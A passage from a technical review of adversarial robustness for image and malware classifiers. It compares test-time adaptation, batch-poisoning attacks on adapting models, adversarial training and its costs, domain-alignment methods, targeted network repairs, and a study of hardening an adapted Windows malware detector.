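Tent removed a third of the errors when given 200 images at a time. With four images at a time it increased the number of errors, and with one it did no better than random guessing among ten classes.

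A newer comparison, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026), covers natural changes of style and source instead of artificial damage. Koziak and Guo trained networks on three kinds of picture and tested them on a fourth, in batches of 64. Tent raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 85.3% on PACS, a dataset of art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, it lowered the average from 75.3% to 72.2%, mostly because accuracy on one collection dropped from 95.3% to 87.6%. On a third dataset, OfficeHome, it changed accuracy by less than one point. So adapting is not guaranteed to help, even without an attacker.

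### Why matching distributions is not enough

Domain adaptation theory puts a limit on how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its inputs change. Datta (2022), in *Learn2Weight*, applies the limit to altered text:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The target error is the classifier's error rate on the new inputs, and the source error is its error rate on data like the training set. The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the same type, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It needs no labels because it counts only disagreements. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint classifier, the one that minimises that sum.

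Adding three inequalities gives the bound. First, when the deployed classifier is wrong on a target input, either the best joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error is at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. Second, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most the divergence. Third, when they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors.

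Datta's experiments on product reviews measured the effect of an ordinary change of subject separately from that of an attack. A classifier trained to recognise positive and negative book reviews classified 88% of them correctly, and 74.5% of magazine reviews. When Datta altered the magazine reviews to fool a different classifier, one trained on magazine reviews, the book classifier's accuracy on them dropped to about 40%. Datta attributes the drop to a larger divergence between the altered text and the book reviews.

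An operator can try to reduce the divergence by making the network's internal features similar on old and new data. But λ depends on the true labels of the new data, and reducing the divergence can increase λ. Suppose a batch contains 50 clean and 50 malicious files, and the network's features normally place the clean files in a low group and the malicious files in a high group. An attack moves 30 of the malicious files into the low group, which now has 80 members, so the classifier gets 70 of the 100 files right.

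To restore the usual even split, the adaptation must move 30 files from the low group to the high one. All 100 classifications are right if it moves the evading files, but only 40 are right if it moves 30 clean files, and about 62 if it chooses at random. The distributions match perfectly in every case, so the unlabelled data cannot show which files were moved. In the worst case, the source error and the divergence are both zero, and λ accounts for the entire 60% error rate.

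### Retraining on the test batch

Some defences go further and retrain the model on each batch before classifying it. Researchers call this transductive learning because the aim is to classify one particular set of inputs rather than find a general rule. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game in which the attacker alters the batch, the defender trains on the altered batch, and only accuracy on that batch counts. The attacker knows the training method but not the random choices the defender will make.

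The defender moves last, which should be an advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues had used this setting in 2020 to prove an unusually broad guarantee. Their method, Rejectron, compares labelled training data with the unlabelled batch, learns which inputs it can safely classify, and declines to answer on the rest. However much the attackers change the inputs, with high probability it accepts and misclassifies only a small share of the batch and rejects only a small share of clean inputs. A variant called URejectron has similar guarantees. The proofs cover types of model with limited flexibility (a bounded "VC dimension"), so they are of little use for deep networks.

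Chen and colleagues tested URejectron with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs. It worked as intended against one standard attack. Under another, altered images that looked almost the same as clean ones passed its check and caused many errors, even though the attack had not been adapted to URejectron. In a test with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness, URejectron rejected every image, although the network classified them correctly. The guarantee does not cover these rejections, since it only limits rejections of unaltered inputs, but they would matter to an operator whose ordinary inputs vary.

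They then attacked two other kinds of transductive defence on CIFAR-10. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) retrains the network for each input, using similar training examples. DANN, a domain adaptation method, trains the network to produce similar features for the training data and the test batch. The table shows the percentage accuracy of both defences and of ATRM, the method Chen and colleagues propose in reply. The adaptive attacks took the retraining into account.

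| Defence | Clean images | Attack not adapted to the retraining | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 93.1 | 97.6 | 8.0 |
| RMC, adversarially trained network | 90.9 | 71.7 | 39.6 |
| DANN | 92.1 | 54.3 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training alone | 86.1 | – | 41.1 |
| ATRM | 85.1 | 60.7 | 53.5 |

RMC's accuracy of 97.6% is higher than its accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the original test was faulty. Against attacks designed to account for the retraining, RMC did not make an adversarially trained network any more robust, and DANN failed almost completely. Aligning the features of clean training images with those of attacked test images gave no protection by itself.

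ATRM (Adversarial Training via Representation Matching) changes what the test batch has to match. It trains the network to minimise

loss on altered training images + α × distance(features of those images, features of the test batch)

where α sets the weight of the second term. The altered training images have known labels, so the network learns to classify attacked images while it makes the test batch resemble them. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose by 12.5 points over adversarial training alone, at a loss of one point on clean images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it rose from 91.6% to 94.3%.

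These figures come from Chen and colleagues, who designed the defence. Each new batch requires another round of adversarial training, which they warn takes a lot of computation. An operator with a day's worth of files to classify overnight might accept that, but it would be too slow for a detector that has to classify each file within a second.

Chen and colleagues also prove that seeing the test batch can help in principle, and it never hurts because a defender can ignore the batch. For any ε between 0 and 1/3, they construct two-class problems in which every method that fixes its model in advance has an error rate of at least (1 − ε)/2, while an efficient transductive method has an error rate of at most ε. With ε = 0.1, these bounds are 45% and 10%. The problems are specially built, and the theorem does not show that malware or image classification is like them.

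### How adaptation gives attackers a new route

An ordinary classifier processes each input separately, so attackers have to alter the input they want misclassified. Once the model adapts to a batch, its output for each input also depends on the others in the batch. In the one-channel example, the clean inputs moved from 0 to −0.38 although nobody had altered them. Attackers who can submit their own inputs can therefore cause errors on other people's inputs.

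Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often attackers could change the label a model gave one image by inserting other images into the same batch of 200. In most of the tests, the attackers knew the model, could see the rest of the batch, and could insert images of any appearance. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of photographs with artificial corruptions, attackers who inserted ten images made the model give a chosen, unaltered image a chosen wrong label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. The attack was less effective on CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images. Attackers who inserted ten images there succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and they needed 40 to succeed in more than 80%.

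The attackers could also degrade the whole batch. Inserting 20 images raised the error rate on the other ImageNet-C images from 47.8% to 79.0% with re-estimation alone, and from 45.5% to 75.0% with Tent. Adapting had lowered the error rate before the attack, but if the model had not adapted, the inserted images would not have affected its error rate on the others.

Inspecting the inputs would not reliably catch this attack. On ImageNet-C, inserting 32 images that each differed from a normal one by at most 8 brightness steps per pixel still gave a success rate near 100%. In a test on CIFAR-10-C, attackers succeeded in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the remaining images fell by only about two points.

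Few real attackers could read everyone else's inputs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) dropped it in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*. Their attackers have a copy of the original model but do not know the adaptation method and never see other users' inputs. They aim to change the model's label only for inputs that carry a certain mark, such as a small patch on an object in front of a camera. Across three datasets, two kinds of mark and five adaptation methods, 67% to 97% of marked inputs received the attackers' chosen label, compared with less than 4% without the attack.

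During the attack, the share of inputs assigned to each class stayed close to normal, so an operator monitoring those shares would probably have noticed nothing. Some adaptation methods ignore inputs with uncertain predictions to avoid learning from bad data, but the attackers' inputs passed these filters because the model's predictions on them had even lower entropy than on ordinary inputs.

With Tent, a contaminated batch can also affect later ones, because Tent carries its changes to γ and β forward, whereas re-estimation starts afresh with each batch. Without labels, the operator may not notice the damage. Adapting to each input separately prevents one input from affecting the predictions for others, but Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a batch.

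### Defences for models that adapt

Wu and colleagues tried three precautions against their own attack: starting from an adversarially trained network, mixing the batch statistics with the stored ones, and using only stored statistics in the last few layers. When the stored statistics had a weight of 60%, an attack using 20 inserted images succeeded against an adversarially trained network in about 20% of trials, and the network lost almost no accuracy on ordinary corruptions. But they expect that attackers who insert more images could still succeed often.

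A later defence, MedBN, replaces the batch mean with a median, so a few extreme inputs have less influence. In the one-channel example, the attack on 20% of the inputs moves the mean to 0.6 but the median only to about 0.32. If the attack added 30 instead of 3, the mean would rise to 6 and the median would stay at about 0.32. But a small, consistent shift still moves the median, and the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen succeeded against MedBN about 80% of the time. They had not adapted the attack to MedBN, so an adapted version could succeed more often.

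Keeping a running average of the model's weights over many updates worked better at first, cutting the same attack's success rate to about 13%. A simple change to the attackers' images raised it back to about 41%, and this attack was not designed against weight averaging either.

Koziak and Guo's SAFER adds an input repair to an existing adaptation method. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image, always including some blurring or removal of fine detail, and compares the network's features for the copies and the original. It discards the version whose features match the others least and averages the predictions for the rest, giving more weight to those that match better. The adaptation method then uses this average. Processing five versions of every image takes roughly five times as much computing.

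In their main tests, attackers without access to the deployed model alter images to fool a separate one, changing each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The table gives accuracy on PACS, averaged over the four kinds of picture. The attacked images count towards the result, unlike in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

| Method | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.1% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
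| Tent | 85.3% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 83.8% | 52.9% | 25.0% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Tent improved accuracy when no images were attacked and reduced it when half or more were. If accuracy changes roughly linearly between these points, Tent breaks even when about a quarter of the images are attacked. MedBN did not help, which is unsurprising because a median is robust only when a minority of inputs are altered.

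SAFER kept accuracy close to its normal level, but so did ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image. Most of the improvement therefore comes from transforming the input. SAFER's more elaborate comparison of image versions added four points of accuracy when every image was attacked and less than one when half were.

Unlike most of the work on these defences, the paper also tests an attack designed with knowledge of the random alterations, though only on the art paintings. Its weakest version reduced SAFER's accuracy to 13–18%, and stronger versions reduced it to 6–9%. The paper gives the starting accuracy as 80–84%, but elsewhere reports about 73% for what appears to be the same test. Simple averaging of the five versions did about as badly as SAFER's weighting, and Koziak and Guo conclude that the weakness is the reliance on random alterations itself.

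## Retraining on attack examples

Adaptation without labels fails when nothing in the data shows which inputs an attacker has altered. Retraining avoids this problem because the model learns from altered inputs together with their true classes. The term covers four procedures with very different costs:

- Fine-tuning continues the deployed model's training for a short time on attack examples that analysts have collected and labelled.
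- Attack-and-retrain loops simulate the attackers' reply to each new version of the model, add it to the training data and train again.
- Adversarial training from scratch creates new attack examples for every batch of training data, before any campaign has begun.
- Targeted repairs leave most of the network alone and change or add a small part.

### What retraining can use that a score correction cannot

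In the four-band campaign, no function of the score can exceed a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, because evading and clean files in band B have the same score. Retraining changes how the model calculates the score from the file, so this limit no longer applies.

Suppose that 50 of the 60 malicious files in band B share an unusual structure, that only 1 of the 20 clean files there has it, and that the old detector ignored it. A retrained detector could flag D, C and the files in B with that structure. It would catch 35 + 3 + 50 = 88% of malicious files with 2 + 8 + 1 = 11% false positives, a balanced accuracy of 88.5%. The advantage over the old score is larger when fewer false positives are allowed. Flagging only D and the unusual files in B catches 85% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 3%, while the best rule based on the old score catches 38% at the same rate.

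The new rule also does little harm once the campaign ends. If ordinary malware in band B lacks the structure, the new rule has a balanced accuracy of 89.5% in normal times, compared with 90% for the original rule and 78% for the decision reversal.

The result of retraining depends on the examples. With only five labelled files from the campaign, the model could just as easily learn a feature that those five share by chance. If the attackers stop producing the unusual structure, the first of the two rules goes back to catching 38% of malicious files. The operator then has to collect new examples and retrain, and must do so again after each change the attackers make.

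### Retraining in rounds

A defender can simulate how attackers will alter their inputs and train on the results. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) studies this approach for inputs described by features that are either present or absent. Its retraining framework, RAD, needs a model of the attacker that takes a classifier and a malicious input and returns the altered version the attacker would send. The defender trains a classifier, applies the attacker model to every malicious training example, and adds each new altered version to the data, labeled as malicious. The defender then retrains and repeats these steps until a round produces nothing new. A finite set of features allows only finitely many altered versions, so the loop must end, though it may take many rounds.

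When it ends, the training errors limit how much damage the simulated attacker can do. For each malicious example i, let aᵢ be the version that the attacker would send now, and let Vᵢ be all versions of that example in the training data. Then

Σᵢ L(aᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ Σ L(v), with the inner sum over every v in Vᵢ

where L is the classifier's loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. The inequality holds because aᵢ is already one of the versions in Vᵢ and no loss is negative. Retraining minimises the right-hand side together with the loss on clean files, so it minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. In terms of plain error counts, if the final classifier misses three of the malicious versions in its training data, at most three of the original examples can evade it.

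The bound can be loose. Vᵢ still contains versions from early rounds that the attacker would no longer choose, and the classifier may raise more false alarms to catch them. The argument also covers only the training examples and the attacker that the defender has modelled. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the loop did nearly as well as an exact optimisation method and could handle much larger problems. They also report that it tolerated errors in the attacker model. Each repeat of the loop requires a complete round of training and a simulated attack on every malicious example.

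### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training merges the two halves of the loop. Its objective is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training input with true class y, and δ is a change that may alter each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximum is the worst loss an attacker could cause on that input. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to keep this worst loss low on average.

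Nobody can solve either half exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between approximations. For each batch:

1. With the weights fixed, the program searches in K small steps for changes that raise the loss.
2. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, using their true labels.
3. It discards the altered inputs and moves on to the next batch.

Unlike RAD, this procedure does not store old attack examples, because it generates new ones against the current weights for each batch. It also needs no labels from an attack campaign, since each altered input keeps the label of the original.

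Ordinary training uses one forward pass per batch to calculate the output and one backward pass to calculate how the loss depends on the weights. Each step of the search for attack examples needs a similar pair of passes, so K steps and one weight update take about K + 1 pairs. With ten steps, training takes about eleven times as long as usual.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) reports training times that fit this estimate on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, seven-step training took 4.2 times as long as one-step training, close to the predicted ratio of (7 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 4. On MNIST, 30-step training took only three times as long as one-step training, while the formula predicts a ratio of more than 15. Fixed overheads probably dominate on such a small network.

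One-step training only doubles the computation, but it can produce a network that resists only one-step attacks. Song, He and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, trained a network this way on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It classified 88.8% of images correctly under a one-step attack but 7.4% under an iterative attack, which searches in several steps. They explain that a one-step search always goes to the edge of the permitted range, so training never includes the altered images inside that range.

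Liu and colleagues looked for a way to provide that variety with less computation. They found that attacks with about five steps caused nearly as many errors as attacks with 30, and that images from partway through the search were already useful for training. Their method, SIM-Adv, therefore takes one step on each pass through the training data, starting from the altered image saved on the previous pass. After a set number of passes, it returns to the original image. Another method, Free-Adv, trains on the same batch several times in a row, taking one step each time. The table compares them on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. The iterative attack starts from a random point within that limit.

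| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 17.9% | 4.8% | – |
| Free-Adv | 74.0% | 49.0% | 38.6% | 7.2 hours |
| SIM-Adv | 77.2% | 54.1% | 43.8% | 7.4 hours |
| Seven-step | 80.8% | 56.3% | 46.8% | 30.9 hours |

SIM-Adv took a quarter of the time of seven-step training, and its robust accuracy was three points lower. Free-Adv did almost as well on CIFAR-10 but classified fewer than 1% of MNIST images correctly under the same kind of attack, so a shortcut that works on one dataset may fail on another. Even the fastest of these runs took hours on a single consumer graphics card, although the images were tiny.

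### Clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

Every robust network in the table scores 11 to 18 points lower on clean images than the ordinary one. This loss is much larger than that from most of the earlier repairs, and it occurs even when there is no attack. A detector that must keep its false-positive rate below 0.1% could not tolerate it.

Larger networks and more training data have reduced the loss of clean accuracy. The hardened CIFAR-10 network that Blau and colleagues started from, for example, had a clean accuracy of 91.1%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of artificial training images. They used the results to make training more efficient and raised the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 74%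 under AutoAttack. Their network beat the previous record with 20% less training computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict from the same measurements that robust accuracy will grow slowly and level off at around 90%. They conclude that scaling alone is not a practical way to improve it much further. People did not do much better in a small test on altered images that had fooled the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some changes within the permitted limit leave an image that no longer shows its original class. A reasonable answer for such an image counts as an error on the benchmark.

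All these figures assume that the attacker stays within the limit used in training. The network that Blau and colleagues started from lost more than half of its robust accuracy under a different type of limit. An operator who retrains on the current attack can expect the same problem when attackers change their method.

### Aligning clean and attacked examples

If adversarial training learns too narrowly from its examples, domain adaptation might broaden what it learns. Song and colleagues treated clean images as the source and attacked images as a target for which one-step attacks provide only a few unrepresentative samples. Their method, Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation (ATDA), adds an alignment term to the usual loss:

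loss on clean images + loss on altered images + λ (mean difference + covariance difference + class term)

The mean and covariance differences compare the network's raw outputs on clean and altered images, and λ, set to 1/3, weights the alignment. Reducing both differences makes the outputs for altered images, as a group, resemble those for clean images.

As with test-time adaptation, the two groups can match perfectly while many images are in the wrong class. To guard against this, the class term keeps a centre for each class and penalises any image, clean or altered, whose output is closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. It can do this because the training images have labels, unlike the batches in test-time adaptation.

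The table shows Song and colleagues' results under an iterative attack, without and with alignment. The attack could change each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about 5 for the house numbers and about 25 for Fashion-MNIST.

| Dataset | One-step training, clean | One-step training, attacked | Ten-step training, clean | Ten-step training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
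| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% → 85.5% | 7.4% → 68.6% | 85.3% → 83.2% | 76.5% → 75.5% |
| House numbers | 86.6% → 82.9% | 44.4% → 53.2% | training failed | training failed |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2% → 84.8% | 49.5% → 58.1% | 83.4% → 83.4% | 53.0% → 60.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7% → 61.6% | 18.0% → 26.2% | 55.4% → 59.4% | 24.0% → 30.9% |

On CIFAR-10, one-step training with alignment reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 53.0% for ten-step training without it, and took a fraction of the computation. Attackers who could not see the network gained little, since CIFAR-10 accuracy under their attacks was about 80% with or without alignment.

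Liu and colleagues disputed these results two years later. With the more common limit of 8 brightness steps, ATDA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.8% under a one-step attack but only about 8% under iterative attacks, barely better than no defence. They argue that Song and colleagues' limit was so small that iterative attacks hardly differed from one-step ones.

They also found that the result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. On MNIST, a smaller rate reduced ATDA's accuracy from 54.8% to 1.2% under an iterative attack with a random start. They argue that smaller updates should bring the network at least as close to the minimum of its training loss, so accuracy would not collapse this way if the loss rewarded robustness. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a deep network's loss has many minima and the learning rate can affect which one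 the network reaches.

Both findings concern ATDA as a whole, and its weakness could come entirely from the one-step examples. Liu and colleagues isolated the alignment term by adding it to 30-step training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and varying its weight. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly under an iterative attack that started from the original image. It fell more clearly under an attack with a random start, especially once the weight reached 0.15, less than half the weight Song and colleagues had used. Liu and colleagues suggest that random starts violate the statistical assumptions behind the alignment.

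The two papers' results agree more than their conclusions do. On Fashion-MNIST, Song and colleagues also found that adding alignment to multi-step training slightly reduced robustness. Their gains of about seven points came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Liu and colleagues did not test the alignment term separately. But the iterative attack behind those gains had no random start, the condition under which Liu and colleagues saw the most harm. Liu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method. The evidence shows that alignment can't make up for one-step training at the usual limit, but it doesn't settle whether alignment helps when added to multi-step training on harder images.

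### Training against a discriminator

Matching means and covariances leaves many other differences between clean and attacked images. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (AFD; Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) uses a second network, a discriminator, to detect them. AFD makes three updates for every batch. The first trains the classifier to label the clean images. The second trains the discriminator to tell clean images from attacked ones by the classifier's internal features. The third changes the layers that produce those features so that the discriminator mistakes attacked images for clean ones. The discriminator is also given each image's true class, so it compares attacked images of cats with clean images of cats, which serves the same purpose as ATDA's class term.

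AFD is based on the bound on target error from the previous section, with attacked images as the target. Bashivan and colleagues argue that adversarial training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because its search can miss the most damaging change. AFD is meant to reduce an upper bound instead, by lowering the clean error and the divergence between clean and attacked features. They therefore expect it to protect better against attacks not used in training. However, the bound applies only to the distribution of attacked images for which the divergence is measured, and a new attack produces a different distribution. The discriminator also only estimates the divergence, and the remaining term in the bound, which they treat as constant, can change as the features change.

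Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of about 8 brightness steps per pixel. The comparison included TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for giving different outputs for an image and its altered version.

| Training | Clean images | Iterative attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
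| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| AFD | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

AFD has the best result under the iterative attack, but it loses most of its lead under AutoAttack. AFD's accuracy drops by 22 points between those two columns, compared with four points for plain adversarial training. The iterative attack had evidently missed many changes that would have fooled the network. Under AutoAttack, AFD gains about one point over adversarial training at the same clean accuracy, and training takes 31% longer.

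The pattern was the same when Bashivan and colleagues averaged accuracy over a wide range of attack strengths. Under the iterative attack, AFD scored 0.56, twice adversarial training's score. Under AutoAttack, AFD scored 0.24, adversarial training 0.22 and TRADES 0.25. They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee robustness against attacks they did not test.

Results for similar methods call for the same caution. In *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) also train a discriminator, and they add a part that predicts the class of each altered image. They report accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.6% on clean images and 71.6% under an iterative attack, compared with the 54.9% they measured for TRADES. Yet halving the permitted change raised accuracy only to 73.8%, although a smaller limit usually makes defence much easier. They tested one one-step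 attack and two iterative ones. Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and AFD's results show that the true figure can be far lower.

### Repairing a small part of the network

All of these methods retrain the whole network on a large labelled dataset. An operator responding to a campaign may have only a few hundred attack examples, and ordinary training works poorly with so few. *AdvRepair* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares several repairs on an MNIST classifier. The table shows one of its tests, which used 200 attack examples in which each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range. PRDNN edits one layer of the network, while REASSURE and AdvRepair add small patches to its output.

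| Repair | Attack examples corrected | Loss of clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 15.5% | 0.7 points | 23 seconds |
| PRDNN | 100% | 6.1 points | 446 seconds |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0 points | 6,801 seconds |
| AdvRepair | 100% | 0.0 points | 75 seconds |

TRADES appears to have trained on those few examples alone, since its running time grew with their number. That would explain why it did much worse than adversarial training usually does on MNIST. Even with 1,000 examples it corrected only about a quarter of them, and on a smaller network its clean accuracy fell sharply.

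AdvRepair leaves the original network N unchanged and gives each attack example its own patch, a small network P whose output it adds to N's. For an attack on the original image x₀, the patch has to correct every image within a distance r of x₀ on each pixel, so that other attacks on the same picture fail as well. A verification program calculates, for each wrong class w and the correct class c, a bound of the form

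F(x)_w − F(x)_c ≤ α·x + β

where F(x) = N(x) + P(x), and α and β are constants for that region. If the right-hand side is negative throughout the region for every wrong class, no image in the region can fool the repaired network. The check is quick because a linear function reaches its maximum over such a region at a corner. With a single pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 and a bound of 2x − 1.5, for example, the maximum is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the repair is proven. If some maximum is positive, training adjusts the patch to reduce it. If that does not succeed, the program divides the region in two and calculates a tighter bound for each half.

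The proof covers only the neighbourhoods of the images that the operator supplied, and the operator needs the unaltered original of each attack example. Someone who receives a malicious file rarely has the version that existed before its author tried to evade the detector. For large networks, Chi and colleagues apply the patches to internal features and estimate the region from samples, so the guarantee no longer holds.

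For any new image, AdvRepair chooses the ten patches whose original images belong to the same class and produced the most similar outputs. It selects them using the clean image and reuses them for all altered versions. In deployment, however, the network may receive only the altered version and may already assign it to the wrong class. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images and recover their true class. Protecting new images then depends on that method, which an attacker could also target.

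*DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also keeps the original network but works on its internal filters, which pick out patterns in an image. It switches off one filter at a time and measures how accuracy on altered images changes. It then creates replacements for the filters whose removal raises accuracy most, or lowers it least. Training on clean and altered images adjusts only these replacements and leaves the original filters unchanged.

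A gate in the first repaired layer determines which set of filters to use. It runs both versions of that layer's selected filters and computes the fraction of positions where exactly one version responds, so three of four positions gives 0.75. Altered images tend to produce higher fractions, so the gate compares the fraction with a boundary halfway between the averages for clean and altered validation images. The network uses the replacements throughout if the fraction is above the boundary, and behaves exactly as it did before the repair if it is below.

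Wei and colleagues report that DeepPatch kept the clean accuracy of six networks on four datasets and made them substantially more robust, while competing methods lost clean accuracy or gained little robustness. They cite earlier work in which raising robust accuracy to 45% on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by as much as 15 points. DeepPatch preserves the old behaviour only for images that the gate sends to the old filters, so clean accuracy still depends on how well the gate sorts images. Their definitions describe images altered by blurring and spatial changes, which are not adapted to the network as an attacker's changes are. An attacker who knew about the gate could try to keep an image's value below the boundary so that the original, unprotected filters process it.

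*AdCorDA* (2024) uses attack methods to improve a classifier rather than to harden it. It finds the training images the network gets wrong and alters each one just enough for the network to get it right. These corrected images replace the originals in the training set, and domain adaptation then moves the network from this easier set back to the real one. The procedure resembles the "source fiction" of Asadulaev and colleagues, except that it changes the network's weights. It needs the labelled training set and comes with no guarantee. Clean accuracy rose by more than five points on CIFAR-100, and the paper also reports greater robustness to attacks. Because the method uses no examples from an attack campaign, it is better suited to maintenance between campaigns than to repairing a detector during one.

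## Adaptation and retraining measured side by side

Most of the results so far come from different tasks, so an operator cannot use them to choose between repairs. A few studies have tested several repairs on the same detector. Some of these cover only natural drift, which is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, but one study of Windows malware measured how attacks affected a detector that was already adapting to drift.

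### Aligning old and new malware

The detector in that study uses AdvDA (adversarial domain adaptation), which *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) introduced for situations where analysts can label only a few of the newest files. "Adversarial" here refers to two parts of a network that compete during training, and has nothing to do with an attacker. AdvDA trains on a large set of older labelled files (the source) together with a small set of recent labelled ones (the target). A generator turns each file into a list of features. A classifier uses the features to decide whether the file is malicious, and a discriminator uses them to guess whether it is old or new. The generator and the classifier minimise

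loss on old files + λ₁ × loss on new files + λ₂ × divergence

where the divergence is large when the discriminator guesses well. Li and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.02. As in AFD, training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the features to mislead it. If this works, what the classifier learned from the old files also applies to the new ones.

Adaptation without labels can match the distributions but put clean files in the malicious group. If a few of those clean files were labeled, this solution would have a high loss on new files, so training would avoid it.

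Operators more commonly update a detector by training a new model on all the data or by continuing to train the old one. Li and colleagues write that earlier tests found both methods ineffective when labels were scarce. They call AdvDA, which two of them helped develop, the best detector for that situation.

### An adapted detector under attack

AdvDA's developers had tested it only on drift. To test it against attackers, Li and colleagues used malware from March to May 2024 as the old data. For each of the five months from July to November, they trained the detector on the old data and 500 randomly chosen labelled files from that month, then tested it on the following month's malware. With fewer than 500 labels, the detector was unusable at low false-positive rates.

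The study set the threshold to give false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, all above the 0.1% that many malware detection tasks require. The clean files had no collection dates, so the study treated clean software as unchanging over time.

The detector converts each program into an image and classifies the image. Li and colleagues tested two attacks on it:

- The image attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows all the model's weights. It can change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 brightness steps. The altered image may not correspond to any working program, so this is a worst case rather than a realistic threat.
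- The file attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the detector's score. It alters the program itself, keeps it working and adds at most 5% to its size.

The repair uses adversarial training to fine-tune a detector that AdvDA has already adapted. Li and colleagues compared nine configurations, including the undefended detector. Six trained on altered images, with either small changes (2 steps) or large ones (8 steps). All six altered the new data. They left the old data unaltered, altered it to cause errors, or altered it to move the model's predictions as far as possible from those on the original images. The other two trained on files altered by the file attack, either new malware only or both old and new.

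The table gives averages over the five windows and three false-positive rates. For configurations trained on altered images, the image attack has the same limit as the one used in training. The last column gives the training time for each monthly update, including the time to create the attack examples.

| Training examples | Image attack succeeds | File attack succeeds | Unaltered malware caught | Hours |
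|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack examples | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small image changes, new data only | 28.6% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Small image changes, old data altered to cause errors | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Small image changes, old data altered to move predictions | 3.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| Large image changes, new data only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| Large image changes, old data altered to cause errors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
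| Large image changes, old data altered to move predictions | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| Altered files, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Altered files, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Making small changes to the old data reduced the image attack's success rate from 28.6% to between 3% and 4% and hardly affected the detection of unaltered malware. Li and colleagues argue that such changes work in much the same way on any image, so robustness learned on old files carries over to new ones. The amount of data may also have helped, since the old training data contain about 3,000 malicious files, while the monthly sample has only 500 files across both classes.

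Altering only the new malware cut the file attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% and lowered detection by just 0.3 points. Altering the old malware too brought the success rate down to 3.2%, but the detector caught 32 to 44 percentage points less of the unaltered malware, depending on the false-positive rate. Training also took 76.8 times as long as for the undefended detector. Attacking the old files took 17.66 hours, almost all of that time, even with 30 processes running in parallel.

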